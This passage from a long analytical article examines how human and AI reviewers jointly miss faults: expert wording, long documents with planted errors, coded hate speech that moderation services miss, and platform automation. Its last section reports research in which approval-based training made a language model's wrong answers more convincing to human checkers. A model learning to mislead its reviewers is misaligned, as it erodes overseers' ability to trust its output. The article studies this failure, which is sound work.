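| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
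| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon were clearly greater than chance. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training them to avoid these features could easily make them penalise them too much. The same could happen with jargon in specialist work, because every new example labelled the technical version as the worse one. Precise medical terms are sometimes necessary, and the study did not test whether the retrained models marked them down in those cases.

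After retraining, the models chose the jargon-laden answer about 22 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for people. However, the published figures imply that the models and people still disagreed on roughly 34 percent of pairs, about what would be expected if their choices were unrelated. This may be partly because the raters often disagreed among themselves about which answer was better.

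### Preference and detection

Most of these studies measured what reviewers liked, not whether they noticed something false. Eriksson's abstracts described real research, and the pairs in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were meant to differ in style. A reviewer who prefers the more technical of two true answers has not missed anything. The neuroscience meta-analysis also found a stronger effect on how satisfied people felt than on how convinced they were.

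Giving weight to technical details can even be reasonable. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society about another study of added neuroscience, objected that the details came from real research and supported the claims in the text. If so, the higher ratings were not necessarily a mistake.

Still, a small effect on a reviewer's impression could noticeably change how many faults get through. As an invented example, take two independent reviewers, a person and a model, who each raise false alarms on 5 percent of sound items and miss 36 percent of faulty ones. These are the reviewers with d = 2 from the earlier discussion of signal detection. Suppose that expert wording can make an item seem less suspicious, or more suspicious, by a fifth of a standard deviation:

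| Effect of expert wording | Person misses | Model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Reassures both | 44% | 44% | 19% |
| Reassures only the model | 36% | 44% | 16% |
| Reassures the model, makes the person suspicious | 29% | 44% | 13% |

If the wording reassures both reviewers, joint misses rise by almost half. If it makes the person suspicious instead, the person's extra vigilance makes up for the model's leniency, but the person would also reject about 7 percent of sound items that use expert wording, up from 5 percent.

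Which row applies probably depends on the rater. Evidence from Eriksson and from Väth and colleagues suggests that a crowd rater with no scientific training is more likely than a specialist to be reassured by a little technical language. A rater with medical training would therefore be a better second reviewer of the false advice in the discharge note than a rater with a degree in another subject, even one who has read a lot of research. The medically trained rater would still have to check the advice itself, because a reviewer can be unmoved by the vocabulary and still miss the error.

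Vague wording raises a different problem, because a vague claim may not be false. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models come to favour vague statements because they are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalise them less. A reviewer who is asked only whether a text is accurate can correctly approve a useless one. Reviewers would also need instructions to identify, for instance, what specific claim the text makes and what evidence would count against it.

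The experiment with altered discharge summaries came closer to measuring detection, but it tested only language models, and the summaries differed from the social media conversations in more than their wording. A direct test would write each false claim in both plain and expert language, do the same for a matching true claim, and give each reviewer only one of the four versions. Comparing how often untrained raters, specialists and AI judges miss false claims and flag true ones would show whether expert wording makes each group more likely to accept a claim, more likely to reject it, or neither.

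## Long material, high volume and little time

The false recommendation in the discharge summary would be hard to find even if it were written in plain language, because it is one line in a long and otherwise genuine document. People reviewing many long documents tire, hurry and come to expect that the next one will be fine, while a long input can make a model less accurate. People and models are more likely to miss the same faults when people skim the documents that models also handle badly.

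### Time and attention

A hypothetical moderator with 400 posts to judge in an eight-hour shift would have an average of 72 seconds for each, even if some were ten-minute videos. A crowd rater paid 20 cents per item would earn 12 dollars an hour by spending a minute on each, and 36 dollars by spending 20 seconds. If one item in 20 is faulty, a rater who approves everything unread is right 95 percent of the time, so a simple accuracy check may not catch them. More effort seems to help. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters who could earn a bonus for accuracy did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong.

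Lapses of attention don't by themselves make people and models miss the same faults. Suppose a person misses 30 percent of faults when reading properly, but skims a third of the items and finds nothing in them. The person then misses 53 percent of faults overall. If a model misses 40 percent and the person skims at random, both miss the same 21 percent of faults (53 percent of 40 percent).

But people are more likely to skim long items. Suppose the person skims the longest third, where the model misses 80 percent of faults, compared with 20 percent in the rest. Their overall miss rates stay the same, but the share of faults that both miss rises to 31 percent, and the person catches 23 percent of the faults the model misses, down from 47 percent.

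### Rare faults

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

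One explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Eye-tracking shows that they more often never look at the target at all. In signal detection terms, wanting stronger evidence is a higher threshold rather than a loss of skill. Some misses happen because people press the "absent" key out of habit, but the effect remains when researchers remove these. It may also occur outside the laboratory. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinical reading procedure, trained readers missed it 30 percent of the time.

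These experiments used images, so the percentages may not apply to text. If something similar happens in content review, a good filter will make the moderator who checks the remaining posts less reliable, because fewer of those posts break the rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules and a model removes 91 of them. The moderator then sees 909 posts, and 9 of them, about 1 percent, break the rules. With Wolfe's percentages, the moderator's miss rate would rise from 16 to 30 percent, and about 2.7 of those 9 posts would stay up instead of 1.4. The filter still helps, since the moderator alone would miss 16. But a test of the moderator on unfiltered posts would overstate how much the moderator adds after the filter, even if the model and the moderator had no blind spots in common.

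A model that judges each post separately should not be affected this way, because it does not see the long run of sound posts before it. It could still learn to expect few faults if they were rare in its training data.

Expecting help can also make people search less. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image when they knew that a program would mark suspicious areas afterwards. Showing the marks late may still be better. In Kunar's own experiments, students learned to look for cancer in mammograms, one in ten of which contained it. They missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first search than when they were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When the students could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them only 34 percent of the time.

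The rare-target effect also complicates tests with seeded items. If an organisation adds 1,000 faulty items to a stream of 10,000 that already contains 100 faulty ones, faults make up 10 percent of what reviewers see instead of 1 percent. With Wolfe's percentages, the test would show a miss rate of 16 percent instead of the usual 30. Adding the seeded items over a much longer period would reduce this problem.

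### Errors planted in scientific papers

Much of the evidence on how models review long material comes from scientific papers with planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 listed each paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages to undermine a claim.

One paper was about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original formula, a bid doubled the reviewer's match score with a paper. In the altered version, a bid added only 0.1, which is often too little to get the assignment, so the method no longer supported the paper's finding that collusion works. The new formula looks plausible unless the reader considers how large match scores usually are.

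The researchers then removed easy errors. Among other checks, they had the model that inserted each error try to find it in a fresh session, and they discarded the error if the model succeeded. Only 32 percent of Gemini's errors and 5 percent of GPT 5's remained after the whole process. The final test had 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

Five models could each list up to ten suspect passages per paper. The list included the planted error 39.1 percent of the time for GPT 5, 35.2 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, and between 19.8 and 23.4 percent for Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap is because GPT 5 and DeepSeek usually listed nine passages and Gemini only four. The first passage listed contained the error only 5 to 9 percent of the time. These scores are low partly because the test excludes errors that a strong model had already found.

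The filtering gives some indirect evidence about which errors are hardest to find. Among Gemini's errors, 47 percent survived when confined to the literature review, or to the experiments and results, compared with 31 percent when confined to the introduction. Among GPT 5's, 16 percent survived when confined to the literature review, but only 3 percent when they ran through the introduction, methods and results. An error that affects several sections may be easier to find because the reader has more chances to notice a contradiction.

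Newer models have done better on other sets of planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 review systems, some of them versions of the same model, on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the weakest found 30. The 11 systems together found 93, so the other ten caught 22 of the 29 that GPT-5.5 missed.

All 11 systems missed the remaining seven errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Litvak had created each of these seven errors by deleting something the paper needed. One deletion removed the information about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and a statement that the paper reported every measure. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but no people took the test, so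 it doesn't show whether a human layer would have helped.

### What length does to a model

Tests with planted errors show that models miss many faults in long papers, but they don't show how many of those faults are missed because of the papers' length. *FLAWS* has no short versions of the same papers for comparison.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolates the effect of length more directly, though it tests mathematics, question answering and coding rather than fault-finding. Five models' accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, or masked it so that the models could attend only to the relevant part. Extra material can therefore lower accuracy even when it doesn't distract the model.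 As a remedy, the paper proposes having the model repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

Results for real documents are similar but harder to interpret. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer's accuracy at finding the errors in withdrawn scientific papers tended to be lower for longer papers. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese, and scored models by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are correct. The best score was about 60 percent on short industry reports and under 10 percent on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. But a prospectus is also a different kind of text, so length may not explain the whole gap.

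An error's position in a document may matter too. Six of the nine models that He and colleagues compared did worst on errors in the middle. One model scored 22.7 percent on errors at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end.

A model may hardly check the material. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two older open-weight models machine-learning papers with 145 planted errors. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1 percent of the errors. When also told to check numbers against tables and statements against figures, they found 22.2 percent, so they had missed some errors because they hadn't checked for them.

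When the models received the figures along with the text, they scored the papers higher and were worse at detecting errors. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received. A hurried person can also write a fluent review from the abstract and a general idea of what such papers contain. If both reviewers do this, both will miss a fault that appears only in the details.

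### People and models on the same long documents

Two of these research teams tested people and models on the same long documents, but neither counted how often both missed the same known fault.

He and colleagues gave 100 of their financial documents to two second-year finance students. To be marked correct, a student had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

| Type of error | Students found | GPT-4o found | Students' objections correct | GPT-4o's objections correct |
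|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 61% | 79% | 83% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge | 45% | 52% | 85% | 43% |
| Reasoning | 44% | 57% | 85% | 28% |

The students missed more errors than GPT-4o but raised far fewer false alarms. If the 100 documents were typical, the share of reasoning errors that both the students and GPT-4o would miss could be anywhere from 0 to 43 percent. The students were not experienced reviewers, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

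*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap in what reviewers chose to criticise. The study compared the official human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* journals with reviews by three AI systems. The manuscripts averaged about 8,800 words, and most came with supplementary files and code. One AI system raised about 27 percent of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised about 26 percent. The three AI systems together raised 46 percent.

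AI reviewers agreed with each other much more often than people did. When one criticism was taken from each of two reviews, the two made the same point 21 percent of the time if both reviewers were AI systems and about 3 percent if both were people. The gap is partly because the AI reviews were shorter. Two identical lists of four separate criticisms would score 25 percent on this measure, while two identical lists of nine, about the average length of a human review, would score 11 percent. Even so, a second AI system probably adds less variety than a person does.

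A reviewer who leaves out a criticism may have noticed the problem and thought it minor, so an omission is not necessarily a miss. The causes are clearer in the comments of the 45 scientists who judged the reviews. They praised the AI systems for reading the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long. But 37 of their 260 comments on weaknesses described an AI reviewer complaining that something was missing when it was in the paper. In one case, the reviewer overlooked an entire calibration procedure. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the systems handle many files, because a system summarises what it has read and loses details when the material exceeds what it can hold.

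People and models therefore probably miss some different faults in long material. People skip laborious checks that a model will do, and a model can lose details that a person would remember. But both may miss a fault that the main argument doesn't draw attention to, and these studies don't show how often this happens. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same fault in a short and a long version of a document and giving both to people and models.

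Using models to reduce reviewers' reading can also add to it. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper. The scientists in the *Nature* study took about seven minutes per judgement, including the time they spent on the papers. At that pace, checking the comments on one paper would take about six hours, and a person with less time would have to skim them.

### Splitting a document into parts

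An obvious response to length is to give reviewers one part at a time. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested OpenAIReview, a system that does this with scientific papers. A model checks each passage against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. It then updates the summary and moves on. With GPT-5.5, the system found more planted errors than the same model did in a single reading:

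| Type of error | Whole paper at once | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small changes to formulas | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Some of the gain may come from making more comments. On another set of papers, the system averaged 19 comments per paper, compared with 3.7 for the best setup that read each paper in one go. The benchmark did not measure false alarms. Users of a public version of the system most often downvoted comments for objecting to something that was not a problem.

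He and colleagues measured the effect of splitting a document into parts without a running summary. When models looked for all types of error at once, splitting raised the average share of errors found from 28 to 38 percent, but the share of objections that were correct fell from 37 to 15 percent. When models looked for one type of error at a time, splitting lowered the share of errors found and raised the share of correct objections. He and colleagues prefer giving the model the whole document, because many of the errors they study are contradictions between distant passages.

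For example, a contract may forbid early termination in one clause and allow it in another. Each clause is acceptable alone, so a reviewer who sees only one has nothing to object to. If someone splits the contract into ten equal parts and the two clauses could be anywhere, there is a one in ten chance that both fall in the same part. Overlapping the parts helps only if the clauses are close together, and checking every pair of parts would take 45 comparisons.

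If every layer receives the same parts, every layer misses these faults. If 20 percent of faults are contradictions of this kind and the document is split into ten parts, 18 percent of all faults are invisible to anyone who reads the parts separately. Two reviewers who each independently miss 30 percent of the visible faults will each miss 43 percent of all faults and jointly miss 25 percent. Replacing one of them with a reviewer who reads the whole document and independently misses half of all faults, whatever their kind, reduces joint misses to 21 percent, even though the new reviewer is less accurate than the one it replaced.

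A running summary can reveal some contradictions, but only if it includes the earlier statement that a later passage contradicts. The model selects what to keep before it processes the later passages, so it can leave out details that turn out to matter. A person who then checks the parts using the same summary will be missing those details too.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because no part contains the fault. A reviewer who sees only one part can't tell whether missing information appears elsewhere, so they will raise many false alarms if they object to everything missing and overlook real gaps if they assume it is covered. To find omissions, someone has to compare the whole document with a list of what it should contain.

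## Coded language in content moderation

Coded abuse may be only a few words long, but someone can read every word and still miss it because its meaning depends on knowledge that a group shares and outsiders lack. This differs from a fault in a long document, which is hard to find because of the surrounding text.

Researchers use the term implicit hate speech for abuse that contains no slurs, threats or other openly hateful wording. *When to Invoke* (2026) lists coded language, stereotypes, insinuation and phrasing that depends on context among its forms. Reviewers need different knowledge to recognise each one. Most adults can recognise a familiar stereotype about a minority, even when it contains no rude words. But if a group has given an ordinary word a hostile second meaning, a reviewer who has never met that meaning will see only the ordinary word. Heavier disguise also makes the message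 harder for the writer's intended readers to understand, so fewer of them will.

The same lack of knowledge causes false alarms. "Queer" was long an insult, but many people now use it to describe themselves. Whether a post containing a reclaimed word like this is abusive depends on who is speaking and to whom. Counter-speech, which answers abuse and often repeats its wording, is hard to judge for similar reasons.

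### Five commercial services

Websites without their own filters can send posts to a commercial moderation service, which returns a score for hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They made more than five million queries in 2024, using four datasets of texts labeled hateful or harmless.

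The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

| Service | Implicit, mostly machine-written (ToxiGen) | Implicit, real posts (SBIC) | Explicit, long (Civil Comments) | Explicit, short (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 |
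| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 |
| OpenAI | 33 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. OpenAI's 33 percent miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the service's published accuracy of 70.3 percent implies that it missed about 54 percent of the hateful ones.

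The choice of threshold caused some of these misses. Perspective gave a hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a harmless one about 83 percent of the time, yet it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts. A website could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless texts.

The services also relied heavily on words that name a group. When the researchers replaced "gay" with the majority term in sentences, the hate score fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. The services had far fewer cues for detecting hateful texts that didn't name their target or used an unfamiliar name for it.

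Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors to find their causes. Depending on the service, they attributed 19 to 28 percent of the misses to implicit hate and another 8 to 15 percent to an unfamiliar name for the target. Counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9 percent of the false alarms, and reclaimed words for up to 10 percent. The researchers also thought that 7 to 12 percent of the apparent misses were not hateful, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

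### Twitch's chat filter

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, a chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch. They used automated accounts to post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets on streams that nobody else could see, and recorded which comments got through.

With its hate filters at the strictest setting, AutoMod stopped 22 percent of the hateful comments overall, but only 6.8 percent of those in the two implicit datasets. In one of those datasets, moving from the most lenient active setting to the strictest raised the share stopped only from 5.3 to 6.4 percent. Twitch users therefore could not fix the problem by choosing a stricter setting.

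AutoMod seems to rely mainly on slurs to detect offensive posts. The researchers took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced each group's name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all of them. The researchers also had GPT-4o write harmless statements, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in a clearly empowering context.

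AutoMod also appears to judge each comment separately. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. The harmless comments were unrelated, so this only weakly tested whether AutoMod could follow a conversation. A moderator who has read the preceding chat may understand a remark that is meaningless by itself, and so could catch comments that such a filter misses.

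### Language models and reclaimed words

General-purpose language models did better than AutoMod when Shukla and colleagues gave them Twitch's guidelines and a sample of the same comments. Platforms are now adopting such models for moderation and writing the policy into the prompt.

Models still have trouble with reclaimed words. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged each post, and the majority decided whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

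The researchers measured how well the systems agreed with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were more accurate than a system that labeled every post reclaimed would have been. They did so only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Results were worst for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where almost every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance predicts.

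OpenAI's moderation system gave many posts that used reclaimed slurs high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of one slur a hate score close to zero. A platform could not correct both errors by moving a single threshold.

Two features of the study may make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, and a system that did not assume this could reasonably reach a different verdict. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist.

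Explaining the policy more fully had mixed results. Adding definitions brought several systems' judgments closer to the annotators' but made two of the general-purpose models worse. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang regard this as general leniency, which increases the risk of missing violations. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests the model may also have become slightly better at telling the two apart.

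The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models repeated the wording of the definitions whether they called a post reclaimed or derogatory. Wrong decisions would still come with the right policy language, which could make the mistakes harder for a moderator to spot.

Knowledge of the community may help more than a clearer policy. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that a system of several AI agents became more accurate and fairer when it used community knowledge to make its decisions.

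### What the annotators could see

The two audits offer some support for the complementarity view. For the ToxiGen results in the table, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all human annotators agreed. The services therefore missed between a third and three-quarters of the texts that every annotator recognised as hateful. AutoMod stopped only 19 percent of the real posts that every annotator found offensive. People who are looking for implicit hate, and have time to think about it, can evidently catch a lot that automated filters miss.

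But this way of choosing texts leaves out the cases that matter most for coded language, because an insult that none of the annotators understood would count as harmless. So the audits cannot show how often people and filters both miss abuse that only insiders understand.

Even within this material, some of the same posts were difficult for both people and filters. When Shukla and colleagues also counted posts that only some annotators had found offensive, the share that AutoMod stopped fell further. Some of those posts may not have been hateful, but the result is consistent with subtle abuse being harder for people and filters to detect.

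Careful reading doesn't remove all disagreement either. The two researchers who classified the commercial services' errors had agreed on definitions and practised together. When they classified a further batch separately, their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for false alarms and 0.59 for misses, even after they excluded texts that either was unsure about.

Annotators' backgrounds matter too. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that automated systems can learn human moderators' stereotypes from their labels. If a model learns from people outside a community to treat friendly uses of a reclaimed word as hateful, an outsider who checks its decisions is likely to agree. Chance and Chang avoided this problem by using labels from community members, but those annotators sometimes disagreed, so a single member's verdict is not conclusive.

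### How platforms divide the work

On the largest platforms, machines now make most first decisions. TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content in the European Union without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (November 2026), Elton reported that the company was reducing human moderation as it moved to an "AI-first" approach, and that dismissed workers were fighting back.

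Meta also plans to rely less on outside review companies and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Dupré recounts that employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams" were left, some with half to two-thirds of their former staff.

The change could improve coverage in languages for which a platform has few or no moderators. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It also says they can adapt to the slang and emoji meanings of small subcultures. However, the announcement gives no error rates for individual languages, and a system that handles a language well can still miss the codes a particular group uses in it.

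The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. But a count of Slovak-speaking moderators would not show how many know the slang of a Slovak extremist group.

Official figures on automation are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that eight large platforms had to submit in a standard format and found problems with the data from all eight. They also cite earlier research that found X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, while the entries for individual decisions in an EU database described those decisions as not fully automated.

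### Reversed decisions

Most official error figures concern false alarms. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). TikTok says 97.6 percent of its automated decisions later proved accurate. Neither figure shows how much abuse platforms missed, because users have no reason to appeal when a platform leaves their abusive posts up.

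Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, not of removals, so there could be up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items, and these could mainly affect communities that use reclaimed words.

Meta also estimates how much violating content remains on its platforms, but the estimate depends on who labels the samples. It attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and procedures. Meta has now begun to use AI for this measurement too. If that AI has the same gaps in knowledge as the AI that removes violations, the statistics will leave out the coded abuse that the removal system misses.

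Independent reviews provide some evidence about the hate speech that platforms miss. Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body that checks disputed decisions against the platforms' own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre's reviewers disagreed with platforms on 70 percent of the 1,433 posts they examined that had been left up after someone reported them as hate speech. They also disagreed with 45 percent of 77 decisions to remove posts as hate speech.

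Someone cared enough to dispute these cases, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary decisions. Some of the abuse also wasn't coded. After one football match, an organisation reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre found that all 20 comments it reviewed broke Meta's rules. Recognising that comparison takes no special knowledge, so the platform's failure must have had another cause, such as too little human review.

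### When both reviewers lack the code

An outside moderator and a model trained on outsiders' labels are likely to know the same codes, the widely known ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that abusive users have ten codes and use each in ten posts. The model knows three of the codes, and a reviewer catches every post that uses a code they know. An objection from either the model or a reviewer is enough to remove a post.

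| Person working with the model | Codes the person knows | Posts that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The same three as the model | 70 |
| Outsider | Three that the model doesn't know | 40 |
| Insider | Eight | 20 at most |

In the first case, the moderator adds nothing. Adding more outsiders who know the same three codes would not help, nor would spending more time on each post. Replacing the outsider with an insider would prevent at least 50 of the 70 joint misses.

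A model will classify a post in an unknown code as ordinary conversation, so escalating only doubtful posts will not get it to an insider who could interpret it. A platform would also have to show insiders a sample of the posts that the model approved with high confidence, or act on reports from people who understand them.

If a model's training data included a group's public discussions, the model may recognise a code that a human rater from outside the group has never seen. This is less likely for codes that are new or that the group uses only in private.

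The right insider to review content also depends on the kind of language. Members of a targeted group are well placed to recognise their own reclaimed words and so prevent false alarms, but they may not know the codes used by people who attack them. Organisations that monitor extremist groups may be better at recognising those codes.

Some of these organisations already act as an extra layer of review. digiQ, a Slovak association for digital safety, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. The centre disagreed with the platforms' decisions to leave the posts up in 84 percent of the cases it reviewed. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either got past the automated filters or never been assessed by the platform. They cannot all count as joint misses by a model and a moderator, because some may not have been reviewed by either.

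Another layer of review helps only if the platform acts on the findings. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar organisations, one Polish and one Belgian. It knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out.

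## Content shaped to win reviewers' approval

People who use a group's coded language may be writing only for insiders, without thinking about reviewers. Other content gets past reviewers because an author or a training process kept the versions that passed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when an author revises a text until it passes or developers train a chatbot on reviewers' ratings.

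This kind of selection raises the joint-miss rate. In the earlier example with 10 percent obfuscated items, a person and a model both missed 0.25 percent of the plain faulty items and 42 percent of the obfuscated ones, or 4.4 percent overall. Out of 1,000 faulty items, about 2 plain and 42 obfuscated ones would pass, so 95 percent of those that pass are obfuscated. If an author then writes new faulty items like those that passed, both reviewers will miss about 40 percent of them. The joint-miss rate rises ninefold even though neither reviewer has changed, so a rate measured on ordinary faulty items no longer applies.

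How much of the approved content is faulty also depends on what authors submit. If b is the share of candidates that are faulty, J the joint-miss rate and s the share of sound candidates that pass both layers, then

share of passed items that are faulty = bJ / (bJ + (1 − b)s)

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 candidates are faulty and that 90 percent of the sound ones pass both layers. With a joint-miss rate of 4.4 percent, 35 faulty and 180 sound candidates pass, so 16 percent of those approved are faulty. If the joint-miss rate is 42 percent, 336 faulty candidates pass and the faulty share rises to 65 percent. The number of approvals also more than doubles, which an organisation could mistake for better content.

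The calculation assumes that 80 percent of candidates remain faulty. But selection also favours sound items, because they pass most often. If an author can produce sound content and imitates everything that passed the first round, 16 percent of the candidates in the second round would be faulty instead of 80 percent. Even with a joint-miss rate of 40 percent, only about 8 percent of what passes that round would be faulty. Selection is therefore most dangerous where sound content is harder to produce than content that only looks sound, for instance when a model cannot do the task or an author is committed to a false claim.

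### Training on human-style approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to spot. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers trained the models using automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program counted as approved if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes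 to judge each program.

| Task and stand-in | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

People accepted 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while the models' true accuracy barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

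The training rewarded only what the automatic stand-in approved. The people who judged the answers had no part in it, but their miss rate still rose. In the programming task, the stand-in's verdicts correlated with a person's almost as closely (0.59) as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63). A second reviewer with the same weaknesses as the first may therefore offer little protection, even if the author has never encountered that reviewer.

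However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, in GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The trained model therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good.

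Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the prompts. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers often lack the time to check a long source.

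Both results fit the selection argument. Training for approval made the model more accurate when it could find the right answer and made its wrong answers more convincing when it couldn't. The 24.1-point rise is therefore a poor estimate for well-run training, but it is more relevant to reviewers who have to judge claims without the source.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and Liang and colleagues found an example. Training for approval raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but on one test set it also increased all four faults they measured, such as vague wording.

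### Several reviewers at once

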